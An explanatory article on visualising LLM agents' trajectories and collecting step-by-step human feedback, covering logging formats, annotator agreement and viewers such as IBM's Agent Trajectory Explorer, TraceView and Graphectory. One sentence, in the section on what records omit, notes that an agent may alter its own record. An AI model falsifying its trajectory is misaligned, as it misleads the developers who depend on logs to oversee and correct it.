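# Visualising LLM agents' trajectories and giving step-by-step human feedback on them

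## What an agent's trajectory records and what people can say about it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It can call tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and it receives each tool's output before it generates its next step. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, carries out the tool calls and keeps the loop going. Each run leaves a trajectory, which is the ordered record of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

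Developers read trajectories to find out why a run failed. They may also want to mark individual steps as right or wrong so they can repair the agent or train a better one. This work is slow. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of human judgements on agents' steps, cites a figure of about two hours for one person to annotate one trajectory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

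### The loop

The usual way of dividing a run into steps goes back to 2022, when Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At time t the agent has just received an observation o_t and must choose an action a_t. It chooses on the basis of its context, the list of everything so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

ReAct expands the agent's choices from A, the set of tool actions, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts. A text from L is a thought. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but the scaffold appends it to the context, and every later choice depends on it. A typical step then consists of a thought, an action (the tool call) and an observation (what the tool returned).

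Yao and colleagues got their main results from Google's PaLM-540B without further training. They gave it a few trajectories that people had written by hand and had it continue in the same way on new tasks. One task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, which is also the source of the run in the Annotrace case. For it, they wrote six examples and gave the model tools to search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. The model answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with thoughts and tools, 25.7% with tools alone and 29.4% with thoughts alone. The combination did better on other tasks.

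Why ReAct did better is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success on AlfWorld, a text game, to the close resemblance between the hand-written examples and the test tasks, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. This matters for reading trajectories because a thought printed above an action looks like the reason for it but may not be. However, the result comes from models that learned the pattern from a handful of examples, and it may not apply to models that developers have since trained to use tools.

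### One short run, raw and readable

The following run is invented. A user asks an agent which of two bridges opened first. The scaffold's log might look like this:

```json
[{"type":"instruction","text":"Which opened first, Tarn Bridge or Moss Bridge?"},
{"type":"thought","text":"I need both opening years. Tarn Bridge first."},
{"type":"tool_call","id":"c1","name":"search","arguments":{"query":"Tarn Bridge"}},
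{"type":"tool_result","id":"c1","result":"Tarn Bridge is a road bridge. It opened in 1931."},
{"type":"thought","text":"Now Moss Bridge."},
{"type":"tool_call","id":"c2","name":"search","arguments":{"query":"Moss Bridge"}},
{"type":"tool_result","id":"c2","result":"Work on Moss Bridge began in 1937. It opened in 1942."},
{"type":"thought","text":"Moss Bridge opened in 1937. I will note both years."},
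{"type":"tool_call","id":"c3","name":"write_file","arguments":{"path":"notes.txt","text":"Tarn 1931, Moss 1937"}},
{"type":"tool_result","id":"c3","result":"ok"},
{"type":"thought","text":"1931 is earlier than 1937."},
{"type":"answer","text":"Tarn Bridge opened first."}]
```

Sorted into steps, the same twelve entries are much easier to follow:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
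| 1 | I need both opening years. Tarn Bridge first. | Search "Tarn Bridge" | It opened in 1931. |
| 2 | Now Moss Bridge. | Search "Moss Bridge" | Work began in 1937. It opened in 1942. |
| 3 | Moss Bridge opened in 1937. I will note both years. | Write "Tarn 1931, Moss 1937" to notes.txt | ok |
| 4 | 1931 is earlier than 1937. | Answer: Tarn Bridge opened first. | (end of run) |

The answer is correct, so outcome feedback, a judgement on the final result, is positive. Step feedback, a judgement on a single step, is negative for step 3, where the model mistook the year work began for the opening year. The mistake didn't affect the answer, because 1931 is earlier than either year, but it left a wrong date in a file that somebody may use later.

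Lucky runs of this kind occur in real data. Yao and colleagues read 50 HotpotQA trajectories in which ReAct reached the right answer and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them. The share was 14% for reasoning without tools. The samples are small (6% of 50 is three runs), but these errors matter when developers reuse the runs. Yao and colleagues then trained smaller models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories with correct answers. If the 6% rate held there too, about 180 of those trajectories contained invented facts or reasoning.

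Conversely, an agent can take sound steps and still get a failing grade. Pisupati and colleagues describe a task from DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, in which an agent computed the right averages and rounded them to two decimals. The task didn't specify a precision, but the automatic check rejected the agent's table because the reference file held the unrounded numbers.

Outcomes still take less work to judge, since a program can often do it. Programmatic checks on single steps are much rarer, as Pisupati and colleagues note, so step feedback comes from people or from judge models, which are language models that score another model's trajectory. Both need a rule for cases like step 4 above, where the comparison is valid but one of the two years is wrong. A codebook (the written rules for annotators) might count only the step where an error begins, or it might count every step that relies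 on the error.

### Message lists and nested spans

Logging systems store such a run in one of two common forms. The first is a flat list of messages in order, much like the log above. Most chat interfaces for models already use such a list, and Pisupati and colleagues define a trajectory as one, containing everything the user, the model and the tools contributed.

The second shape comes from the monitoring of ordinary software. A span is one timed operation. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, each span carries a name, a start and an end time, an identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that contains it. A span without a parent is the root. All spans of one request share a trace identifier, and a viewer can rebuild the hierarchy from these fields alone. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for this sort of monitoring, and it has extended them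 to language models. Under its conventions a span named `invoke_agent` covers the whole run, a `chat` span covers each model call, and an `execute_tool` span covers each tool call. With invented times, the bridge run becomes:

```
invoke_agent bridge-helper     0.0 – 8.1 s
  chat                         0.0 – 1.4 s
  execute_tool search          1.4 – 2.0 s
  chat                         2.0 – 3.1 s
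  execute_tool search          3.1 – 3.8 s
  chat                         3.8 – 5.9 s
  execute_tool write_file      5.9 – 6.0 s
  chat                         6.0 – 8.1 s
```

The tree shows where the time went, and if an orchestrator had handed part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans would appear below the operation that started it. A flat list has no natural place for timing or nesting. The tree lacks the text of the messages, but this can be stored as attributes of the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* prescribe a format in which each message has a role (user, assistant or tool) and one or more parts, and an identifier links a tool's response to the call that produced it. Many monitoring products print these attributes as raw JSON, which OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes as difficult to read. The article recommends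 a viewer that turns them back into a conversation. Cloudflare, which hosts web applications and agents, displays the same data both as a "session replay" of the conversation and as a waterfall chart of the spans.

Each model call's input attribute holds the chat history that the model received, so the fourth `chat` span above would repeat nearly the whole run. If every step adds the same amount of text, n model calls store about n(n+1)/2 times that amount. The record of a long run is therefore very large, and a viewer has to remove the repeats before a person can read it.

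The table and the tree also divide the trajectory into steps differently. The table has four steps, while the tree has seven operations below the root. An annotator who labels "each step" may mean either, so per-step error rates from two tools are not comparable until someone has checked that both define a step the same way.

A common format would let one viewer read the logs of every agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions do not yet provide one. The published pages mark them as in development, and the project has since moved them to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the vendor TrueFoundry's site, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there as of 21 August. For now, most tools need adapters, code that converts one log format into another.

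### What the record may leave out

A trajectory can look complete but lack the information needed to find an error. The most common reason is a setting that leaves out the text of instructions, messages and tool results. This text is often bulky and may contain personal data, so OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default. Developers can switch recording on, or store the text elsewhere under separate access rules and keep only a reference on the span. With the default setting, the log of the bridge run would contain only the tree above, the model's name and some token counts, so nobody could find the error in step 3.

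What a trace records by default can differ even within one company's service. Cloudflare supports both Think, an agent framework that omits message and tool contents unless the developer asks for them, and Flue, which includes them unless the developer opts out. When contents are recorded, size limits may truncate long messages, reasoning and tool results. Cloudflare also deletes the data after three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan, and warns in its documentation that traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation".

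A trajectory may also lack the model's full reasoning, because some model providers return only a summary of it or nothing at all. The scaffold can then log at most a paraphrase as the "thought" for a step.

A log also doesn't record the state of the outside world. After step 3, it contains the tool's reply, "ok", but not the current contents of notes.txt. Some tasks are judged by that state. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, grades an agent mainly by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. A person who has only the messages has to infer whether the change was made.

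When the context of a long run approaches the model's input limit, the scaffold may replace earlier parts with a summary, a process called context compaction. The original text is lost if the log keeps only the latest context. Logging every model call preserves the text, but the reader must remember that after compaction the agent had only the summary of those parts. A step that ignores an early instruction may look careless beside the full history when the summary had in fact dropped the instruction. A record can also be false because an agent altered it, a problem that the METR and Redwood investigation deals with.

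### Forms of feedback

People can respond to a step in several ways. In rising order of information, and generally of effort, with step 3 as the example:

1. **Thumbs up or down.** The annotator marks the step as bad. That is at most one bit, with no hint of what went wrong or whether the fault lies in the thought or in the action.
2. **A category.** The annotator chooses "reasoning error" from a fixed list. The judge models in *Counsel* worked with four kinds of error (in dealing with the user, in reasoning, in the use of tools and in the workflow) plus "none". Categories allow counting across many runs, but only of the things that the list foresees.
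3. **A comment.** "1937 is when work began." Now a developer knows what happened, though somebody has to read the comment, and two annotators will word the same complaint differently.
4. **A rewritten step.** The annotator replaces the thought with "Moss Bridge opened in 1942" and corrects the note. This supplies an example of the right behaviour, which training can use directly.
5. **A rerun from the edited step.** The scaffold restores the run as it was before step 3, inserts the correction and lets the agent carry on. The annotator can then see what follows from the change.

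The last two are old by the standards of the field. Yao and colleagues proposed "thought editing", in which a person corrects an agent during a run by changing its thoughts. A rerun needs a checkpoint, which is a saved state to start from. It also has to undo the agent's effects outside the log, or notes.txt will still hold the old date. A single rerun is weak evidence that the correction caused a different result, because models usually pick their words with some randomness and the second run might have gone differently without any edit. Separating the correction's effect from chance takes several reruns with the correction and several without it.

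People can also give feedback on another judgement. In *Counsel*, a judge model flagged steps and explained what was wrong with them, and people then labelled each flag as "spot on", as right about the location but poorly reasoned, or as something the judge should not have flagged. They could also add a comment. Labelling took about 20 minutes per trajectory on τ-bench and 30 on DA-Code, even with the candidate errors already marked.

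### Agreement between annotators

If two people label the same steps and often differ, their labels are of little use. The simplest measure, the share of steps on which they agree, flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the two would reach if each kept to their own overall proportions of labels but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 steps:

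| | B: faulty | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: sound | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 steps, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would say "faulty" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both "sound" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is far less impressive than 80% agreement. A third annotator who called every step sound without reading any would also agree with A on 80 steps, but would get a kappa of 0.

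A high kappa means that annotators apply the labels consistently, but the labels can still be wrong. If A and B both skim the second search result and mistake 1937 for the opening year, both will mark step 3 as sound, and their agreement will go up. Checking correctness requires comparing the labels with something other than the annotators' opinions, such as the source page, a test that the code must pass, or errors that the researchers planted.

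*Counsel* shows why the two should be kept apart. Its three annotators, each with more than ten years of experience in data science, reached a respectable 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two people. That figure comes from a first batch of 15 trajectories that all three labelled. Each remaining trajectory went to one annotator, with periodic checks by a senior colleague. All three saw the judge model's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken one could have swayed them all in the same direction. They also reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that their data can therefore measure how often a flag is right, but not how many errors the judges missed.

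## A step-by-step viewer with thumbs up and down: IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer

The simplest way to make a trajectory readable is to have a program build a table like the one for the bridge run. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application from IBM Research that does this for people who build or study agents, and also lets them mark parts of a step as good or bad. The *Demonstration Program* of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lists it among the exhibits at the 2025 AAAI conference, held in Philadelphia from 25 February to 4 March.

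### From a directory of files to a line of triples

The user gives the application a directory of trajectory files, which can have any structure as long as they are valid JSON, the text format of the bridge log. The user also supplies a formatting plug-in, a class written in TypeScript that converts one kind of file into the application's standard structure. The display and feedback controls use only this standard structure, so a new agent framework needs a new plug-in but no change to the viewer.

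Developers who work with several frameworks can keep all their files in the same tool. Each file then needs a `type` field at its top level, and a mapping in the configuration assigns a plug-in to each value of that field. The bridge log would not qualify as it stands, because it is a bare list whose `type` fields all sit inside the entries. With a wrapper around it, and an invented name for the format, the file would begin like this:

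```json
{"type": "bridge-agent",
 "entries": [
   {"type": "instruction", "text": "Which opened first, Tarn Bridge or Moss Bridge?"},
   {"type": "thought", "text": "I need both opening years. Tarn Bridge first."},
```

The application would read `bridge-agent` and load the matching plug-in. Desmond and colleagues don't print an example of one, but for this log a few rules would do:

1. Start a new triple at each thought.
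2. Enter the tool call that follows as the action.
3. Find the tool result with the same `id` as the call and enter it as the observation.
4. Treat the final answer as an action without an observation.

The result is the four-row table of the bridge run. The plug-in can also introduce mistakes. If an agent starts two searches at once and the plug-in pairs calls with results by their position in the file instead of by `id`, the page on Moss Bridge may appear beside the search for Tarn Bridge. A reader would then blame the agent for a conversion error. The `type` field is another weak point, because somebody has to make sure that every file has one. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) later built adapters that recognise a file's format from its contents.

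The viewer shows the run as a sequence of turns, each with a thought, an action and an observation. Desmond and colleagues took this layout from ReAct and gave each element its own appearance so that readers can tell them apart.

### Two views of one run

The line of triples suits a reader who wants to follow the agent's reasoning and actions. Desmond and colleagues also suggest using it to present an agent to people outside the development team, who are unlikely to read JSON.

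A second mode shows the raw context element by element, much as the inspector of the coding agent SWE-agent does. It is for readers who care about the model calls and need to see the text the model worked from, which may contain the cause of a strange step. Suppose the bridge agent's instructions had included the line "For every bridge, note the year in which work began." The entry "Moss 1937" in notes.txt would then be correct, and the only mistake in step 3 would be in the thought, which gives 1937 as the opening year. A reader who looked only at that triple would probably mark the action as an error too. In the raw view, the reader could find the instruction, but would have to go through a lot of irrelevant text.

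Other viewers combine the two. AgentXRay, part of the AgentLab toolkit for web agents presented in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), shows a run's goal, observation, action and prompts on one screen. In *AgentDiagnose*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025) group AgentXRay with IBM's tool and the Trajectory Visualizer of the coding agent OpenHands as step-by-step replays. They object that these tools show what an agent did without analysing how well it made decisions, such as how well it recovered from a mistake. The objection is fair, though IBM's tool does let readers record their own verdict.

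### What one negative mark leaves open

Readers can mark individual thoughts and actions as positive or negative. Separate marks are better than a single rating for the whole step, because a reader can approve of the reasoning and reject the tool call, or the reverse. Desmond and colleagues still call this form of feedback limited.

Suppose the user of the bridge agent notices the wrong date in notes.txt, which reads "Tarn 1931, Moss 1937", and asks the agent to correct it. The agent has one tool that overwrites a whole file and another that replaces a piece of text within a file. Its next step could go wrong in at least three ways:

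| Fault | Thought | Action | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Moss Bridge opened in 1942. I will correct the file. | Overwrite notes.txt with "Moss 1942" | Thought positive, action negative |
| Wrong argument | Moss Bridge opened in 1942. I will correct the file. | Replace "1931" with "1942" | Thought positive, action negative |
| Right action, wrong reason | The later year on a page is always the opening year. | Replace "1937" with "1942" | Thought negative, action positive |

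A wrong tool and a wrong argument get identical marks, although they need different fixes. Overwriting the file deleted the entry for Tarn Bridge, and the developer might respond by describing that tool more clearly. That would not help the agent that replaced 1931, since it picked the right tool but confused the two bridges. In the third case, the marks do separate a bad reason from a good action, but only if the reader examines both. Someone who checks only the corrected file will find nothing wrong, and the agent may apply its false rule to the next page, where the later year could be the date of a repair.

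A fault outside the agent is even harder to record. If the search tool returns an article about a different Moss Bridge, the agent's thought and action may both be reasonable. The marks cover thoughts and actions, so the reader has no obvious way to flag the observation.

Missing marks are also ambiguous. A run of 40 steps contains up to 80 thoughts and actions. If a reader marks three of them as negative and leaves 77 blank, nobody can tell whether the reader approved of the 77 or gave up after step 12. An error rate of 3 in 80 would be right in the first case and far too low in the second. Desmond and colleagues also don't define "positive". One reader may mark a harmless but unnecessary search positive because it was correct, while another may mark it negative because it wasted time. A codebook would settle such cases. Annotrace instead has readers answer written questions such as "what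 went wrong?"

Desmond and colleagues planned to let readers rewrite the agent's thoughts and actions and add free comments. In the first case, a reader would replace the overwrite with an edit of "1937", and in the second would change only the argument, from "1931" to "1937". The developer could then see which mistake the agent had made.

A comment would add the reason for a correction. "This tool deletes everything else in the file" applies to other files and tasks, while the rewritten call works only for this file. In the third case, a reader might rewrite the thought as "The page gives 1942 as the opening year." Without a comment, a developer might think only the wording had changed and miss the false rule behind the original thought.

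Rewriting a step in a finished record does not change the old observation or any later steps, so the developer must rerun the agent to see the effect of the correction. The interface of *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, has a function for this.

This feedback does not reach the agent automatically. Desmond and colleagues leave how developers should apply it as an important question for later work. As a possible model, they mention ConstitutionMaker, which converts people's critiques of a chatbot into written principles. For the bridge agent, one such principle might be "To change a single entry, edit the file and do not overwrite it", which the developer could add to the agent's instructions. The developer would then have to check that it helped, so Desmond and colleagues also want a way to compare trajectories from before and after a change. Developers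 could also choose training data by the quality of the steps, as Ou and colleagues did with scores from a judge model.

### Runs that do not form a line

A sequence of thought, action and observation triples suits an agent that repeats those three steps in that order. Desmond and colleagues acknowledge that this layout may suit other agents poorly, and they doubt that any single layout will suit every agent.

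One design they cite, ReWOO, separates reasoning from observations. Its model plans a series of tool calls before the software carries out any of them. A plug-in could still sort such a run into triples, with each part of the plan beside its call and its result. But the display would mislead readers, who would assume that the model had seen the first observation when it wrote the second thought. They might mark that thought as careless for ignoring a result that did not yet exist.

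Tree-shaped runs raise a different problem. In Tree of Thoughts, another design that Desmond and colleagues mention, a model tries several continuations from the same point and pursues the more promising ones. If a linear display shows only the branch that led to the answer, the reader can't see which alternatives the model rejected. If it lists the branches one after another, a thought may appear directly below one it does not build on. Graphs, in which separate paths can join again, are no easier to show in a linear display.

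With several agents, the designer of a viewer must also choose the order in which to show the steps. Suppose an orchestrator assigns Tarn Bridge to one sub-agent and Moss Bridge to another, and both start at once. If the viewer shows the steps in order of time, the two sub-agents alternate, and the reader has to keep the two threads apart. If it shows one sub-agent after the other, each thread is clear, but the reader loses track of what one had found when the other acted. Desmond and colleagues add that readers of such runs must understand the agents' profiles, their interactions and how they reach decisions together. Some later tools draw graphs, including *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which labels how thoughts, actions and results relate to one another.

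Length is a problem even for a strictly linear run. Ou and colleagues point out that trajectories can have hundreds or thousands of steps. At 20 seconds per triple, a 1,000-step run would take more than five and a half hours to read. Desmond and colleagues don't describe any summary or automatic flag that would suggest where to start.

### Evidence and availability

Desmond and colleagues did not report a user study, which is unsurprising because the AAAI programme asked for a live demonstration and a short paper, and theirs has only two pages of text. It is unknown whether people find errors faster with the viewer than in the JSON files, or whether their marks improve an agent. Researchers could answer the first question with a modest experiment in which they plant errors in a set of runs, give half the readers the viewer and the other half the raw files, and compare how many errors each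 group finds in the same time.

The closest evidence comes from a related IBM project, *SEAVIEW* (Bula, Pujar and colleagues, 2025), which shares one author with the earlier paper and credits it as inspiration. SEAVIEW is a viewer for experiments in which a coding agent attempts many tasks. The team asked ten researchers and developers about two jobs: finding the runs that failed because of the set-up, such as a model timeout or a crashed container, and comparing an agent before and after a change. All ten considered the first job useful, and nine the second. Eight had done the first themselves, taking about 15 minutes per experiment on average. Seven had done the second, typically in 10 to 30 minutes.

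So developers do spend time on this work, and about half of them had written scripts for it. But Bula and colleagues asked how long the jobs took without their tool and did not time anyone using it, so their data don't fully support their conclusion that it saved people time.

Both jobs also involve whole sets of runs, which a viewer for single trajectories handles badly. Bula and colleagues criticise the Agent Trajectory Explorer for having no statistics for software engineering and no way to compare experiments. A developer who has just changed a prompt wants to know which tasks the agent now solves and which it no longer solves. SEAVIEW lists both groups and lets the developer compare the old and new trajectories for a given task. Sorting out the technical failures first also prevents misplaced step feedback, since a reader who doesn't know that the container crashed may blame the agent's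 last action.

Desmond and colleagues wrote that they planned to open-source IBM's tool "upon internal approval", but no public release was apparent as of October 2026, and the paper's proceedings page has no link to any code. Developers who want a viewer of this kind can use the one from OpenHands, which has a public repository, or Explorer, which Invariant Labs' *Releasing Explorer & Testing* (2024) announced as open source two months before the AAAI demonstration.

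## Drawing coding agents' runs as graphs: TraceView and Graphectory Viewer

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a function that crashes. At step 6 it runs the tests, and one result shows that the function also fails on empty input. At step 31 it edits the function, which stops the crash but still doesn't handle empty input. In a viewer that shows one step after another, as IBM's does, both steps look reasonable, and only a reader who still remembers step 6 will spot the mistake. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that an agent may use something it produced many steps earlier, while two neighbouring steps may be unrelated.

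A graph can show these relations with arrows, but somebody has to decide which steps to connect and what each arrow means. Researchers have tried doing this by hand, with fixed rules, and by tracing the files and data that each action uses.

### Five labels per step

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, did it by hand. They took 40 runs from each of three agents that repair faulty programs: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. The 120 trajectories contained 2,822 steps, each with a thought, an action and a result (their word for the observation). They then labelled how these parts relate:

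| Pair | Labels |
|---|---|
| Thought → action in the same step | alignment, misalignment |
| Thought → next thought | follow-up, refinement, redundancy, divergence, contradiction |
| Action → next action | follow-up, refinement, repetition, divergence |
| Result → next thought | follow-up, refinement, no influence, misinterpretation |
| Result → next action | informative, triggering, no influence |

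That makes five labels for almost every step, or about 14,000 in total. Sajadi and colleagues say the first round of labelling alone took months.

The labels revealed differences between successful and failed runs. In OpenHands' successful runs, 1.0% of actions did not match the thought before them, compared with 3.5% in its failed runs. A single mismatch can waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent's thought was to refine a plausible fix, but it submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the run continued until step 38.

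Some labels, such as divergence, don't necessarily indicate a problem. Divergence between consecutive actions was more common in RepairAgent's successful runs (26.1%) than in its failed ones (16.7%), because an agent also diverges when it moves from searching to fixing. All these percentages are based on only about ten successful runs per agent.

### TraceView: a person chooses every label

Sajadi and colleagues presented TraceView in June 2026 so that researchers would no longer have to do this work in raw logs and spreadsheets. A user goes through four stages:

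1. Upload a run. TraceView accepts SWE-agent's JSON files, command logs in a related format, and text files with marked thoughts, actions and results. It converts them all into the same ordered steps.
2. Give each action one of eight categories, such as "search", "generate fix" or "run tests".
3. Label the relations. TraceView proposes pairs from fixed templates, which cover the same five types as in the table above, and shows the text of both parts beside the available labels. The user picks one.
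4. Open the graph.

The reader starts with an overview that shows each step as one node, marked with the step's number and category. A detailed view splits each step into three nodes. The reader can filter the graph to show one family of relations, such as loops (redundancy and repetition) or negative relations (misalignment, misinterpretation and contradiction). Suppose a test fails and the agent's next thought is "The bug was fixed." If the user has labelled this pair as a misinterpretation, a later reader can filter for negative relations, find the arrow between the two nodes, and click on the result to read the error message.

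TraceView makes each label easier to enter but does not reduce the number of labels. A run of 40 steps has 196 pairs to label (40 within a step and 4 × 39 between neighbouring steps), and the user must also categorise 40 actions.

The labels also need a stricter codebook. Bouzenia and Pradel use "informative" only for a result that feeds into the next action. In one example, Sajadi and colleagues use it for a result that feeds into the next thought, which Bouzenia and Pradel's older scheme would call a follow-up or a refinement. Counts from the two sources may therefore differ even where the agents behaved alike.

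A more serious limit is that the templates connect only parts of the same step or of neighbouring steps, so TraceView would draw no arrow between the test at step 6 and the edit at step 31. Bouzenia and Pradel deliberately left out distant relations because they are hard to label and interpret consistently, and TraceView inherits this restriction. Its graph helps with local faults, such as an ignored error message or a repeated command, but the reader must still rely on memory to find faults that involve distant steps.

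### Five opinions of TraceView

Five computer science researchers tried TraceView on a sample repair run, from labelling to the finished graph. Their task was to inspect the repair and note anything confusing in the interface. They then answered open questions and rated statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Median |
|---|---|
| The main sections are easy to understand | 4 |
| The accepted input formats are clear | 5 |
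| Action previews are long enough for labelling | 4 |
| The pop-up view is useful for longer logs | 5 |
| The pop-ups for each pair give enough evidence | 5 |
| The graph is interpretable without guessing | 4 |
| TraceView is more efficient than raw logs | 5 |
| The graph makes the trajectory easier to scan | 5 |
| The overview and detailed views are useful for analysis | 5 |

At least one participant gave the statement about guessing the lowest possible rating. Participants complained that nodes had names like "T0" and "A0" instead of short summaries, and that some diagonal arrows were hard to interpret. They couldn't always see from the graph why a relation counted as a misalignment. Short text previews sometimes lacked context, and long ones were hard to scan.

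This survey measured only participants' opinions. Sajadi and colleagues did not time the participants, check whether they had understood the run correctly, or have them do the same task with raw logs, so "more efficient than raw logs" is the participants' impression. The researchers wanted feedback on the design and plan a larger study.

### Graphectory: rules choose the labels

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Graphectory, a method that builds a graph without labelling by the user. Each distinct action (a command with its arguments) becomes one node. If the agent repeats an action exactly, an arrow leads back to the existing node. Thoughts get no nodes, because they are hard to tell apart and every action follows from one anyway.

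The graph has two kinds of arrows. Temporal arrows follow the order of the run. Structural arrows lead from a folder to a file inside it, or from a file to a block of its code.

Each node also gets a phase: localisation (finding the fault), patching (changing the code), validation (checking the change) or "general" for everything else. Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently sorted the agents' tools into these phases, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. Many tools serve more than one purpose, so a node's phase also depends on the steps before it. For example, running `pytest`, a testing tool, counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it.

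Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in Django, a web framework. SWE-agent with the model Devstral Small fixed it in 15 steps. As a list, the run looks like this:

| Steps | Action | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Work down through the folders to `client.py` | Localisation |
| 5 | Write a test that reproduces the bug | Localisation |
| 6–8 | Edit `client.py` three times | Patching |
| 9–10 | Try the same edit twice, failing both times | Patching |
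| 11 | View `client.py` again | Localisation |
| 12 | Edit a different block | Patching |
| 13 | Run the test from step 5 | Validation |
| 14–15 | Submit the patch | General |

The temporal arrows of the graph, with the folders and the submission shortened to one node each, are:

```
folders → client.py → write test → edit 1 → edit 2 → edit 3 → failed edit
failed edit → failed edit      (step 10 repeats step 9)
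failed edit → client.py        (step 11 returns to an earlier view)
client.py → edit 4 → run test → submit
```

The full graph has 13 nodes for 15 steps, because steps 10 and 11 repeat earlier actions. The two backward arrows show at a glance where the agent got stuck. The run's sequence of phases is LPLPV.

SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 fixed the same bug in nine steps with a single edit. The run's sequence is LP because the agent submitted the patch without running a test. The graph also shows that the agent entered the wrong subfolder and went back up to the parent folder. Both runs fixed the bug, so outcome feedback would be identical for them.

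*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, August 2026) turned the method into a browser tool. A parser splits chained shell commands and converts the tool calls of each scaffold, such as SWE-agent or OpenHands, into a common format. The software then assigns phases and merges repeated actions into single nodes. Clicking a node opens the full thought, action and observation for every step at which the agent performed that action.

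Across 3,973 runs, the average log had 35,664 lines, and the average graph had about 35 nodes and 50 arrows. Most of this reduction comes from moving the text behind the nodes, and a reader who wants to know why the agent did something must still open that text. Merging repeated actions makes the graphs only about 15% smaller on average.

### Phases in successful and failed runs

The viewer can also combine many runs in a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band shows how many runs moved from one phase to another. Users can filter the diagram by outcome and compare solved and unsolved tasks.

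Liu and colleagues had already made this comparison for two scaffolds and four models, each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked. Solved runs almost always ended in validation. Unsolved ones often ended in localisation or patching, and tended to repeat phases. The contrast is weaker in some of the pairings, as the most common patterns for tasks of medium difficulty show (ignoring how long each phase lasted):

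| Scaffold and model | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Devstral Small | L P V P V | L P V P V P V |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 | L P V | L P V P V |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3 | L P V | L P V |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | L P V L V | L P V L V |

In the last two rows, the pattern does not indicate the outcome, because Claude Sonnet 4 explored widely and tested repeatedly whether or not it succeeded. It was the strongest of the four models, so developers may learn even less from the phase patterns of newer models.

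A disorderly pattern may also be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. SWE-agent stopped when a task had cost $2, and OpenHands stopped after 100 iterations. An agent that cannot solve a task keeps trying until it reaches the limit, which may interrupt it in the middle of any phase. In one run, Devstral Small tried to edit the same file 183 times before it reached the cost limit.

### A test that suited the graph

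Jyu and colleagues did measure performance. Their five participants ranged from people with basic knowledge of computer science to professional developers. Each used SWE-agent's command-line viewer on 25 runs and then Graphectory Viewer on another 25, with ten minutes for each set. In both, they had to find runs that contained:

- a command repeated at least 20 times
- a thought that continued across consecutive steps
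- at least two loops of the same command
- a thought of more than 700 characters before the submission
- an observation of more than 20,000 characters.

The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with the command-line viewer, and none finished in time. With the graph, they got 21 right, and three finished in five to eight minutes.

The difference is large, but the set-up favoured the graph. Everyone used it second, after practising the same tasks. The tasks also suited the display, which draws repeated commands as loops and gives longer thoughts larger arrowheads. A short script could do most of these tasks without a viewer. Participants never had to work out why an agent had failed, so the study shows that people can find conspicuous features faster with the graph, but not whether they can diagnose a run better.

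### Following files and data: AgentTrails

Neither tool would connect the early test result to the late edit in the opening example. AgentTrails might, because its graph has separate nodes for tool calls and for their results, such as files and values. An arrow leads from each call to its results, and from each result to every later call that uses it.

The program finds the most reliable links by matching text. Let K(e_j) be the names that identify an output e_j of call j, such as a file path or a web address. The program links that output to a later call i if at least one of those names appears in the call's arguments:

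K(e_j) ∩ refs(args_i) ≠ ∅, with j < i

In the Django run, this would connect the test file from step 5 to the command that runs it in step 13. Weaker evidence, such as a shared value or column name, yields only a candidate link. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes, which the program accepts if they are consistent with the order of the run and the structure of the graph. Exact links, candidate links and the model's changes remain distinguishable, so a reader can see which arrows are based on guesses.

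Wu and colleagues show the benefit on a physics task in which an agent combined several quantities into one constant and used it in two later calculations. Readers can see this in the graph, whereas the log gives only the order of the calls.

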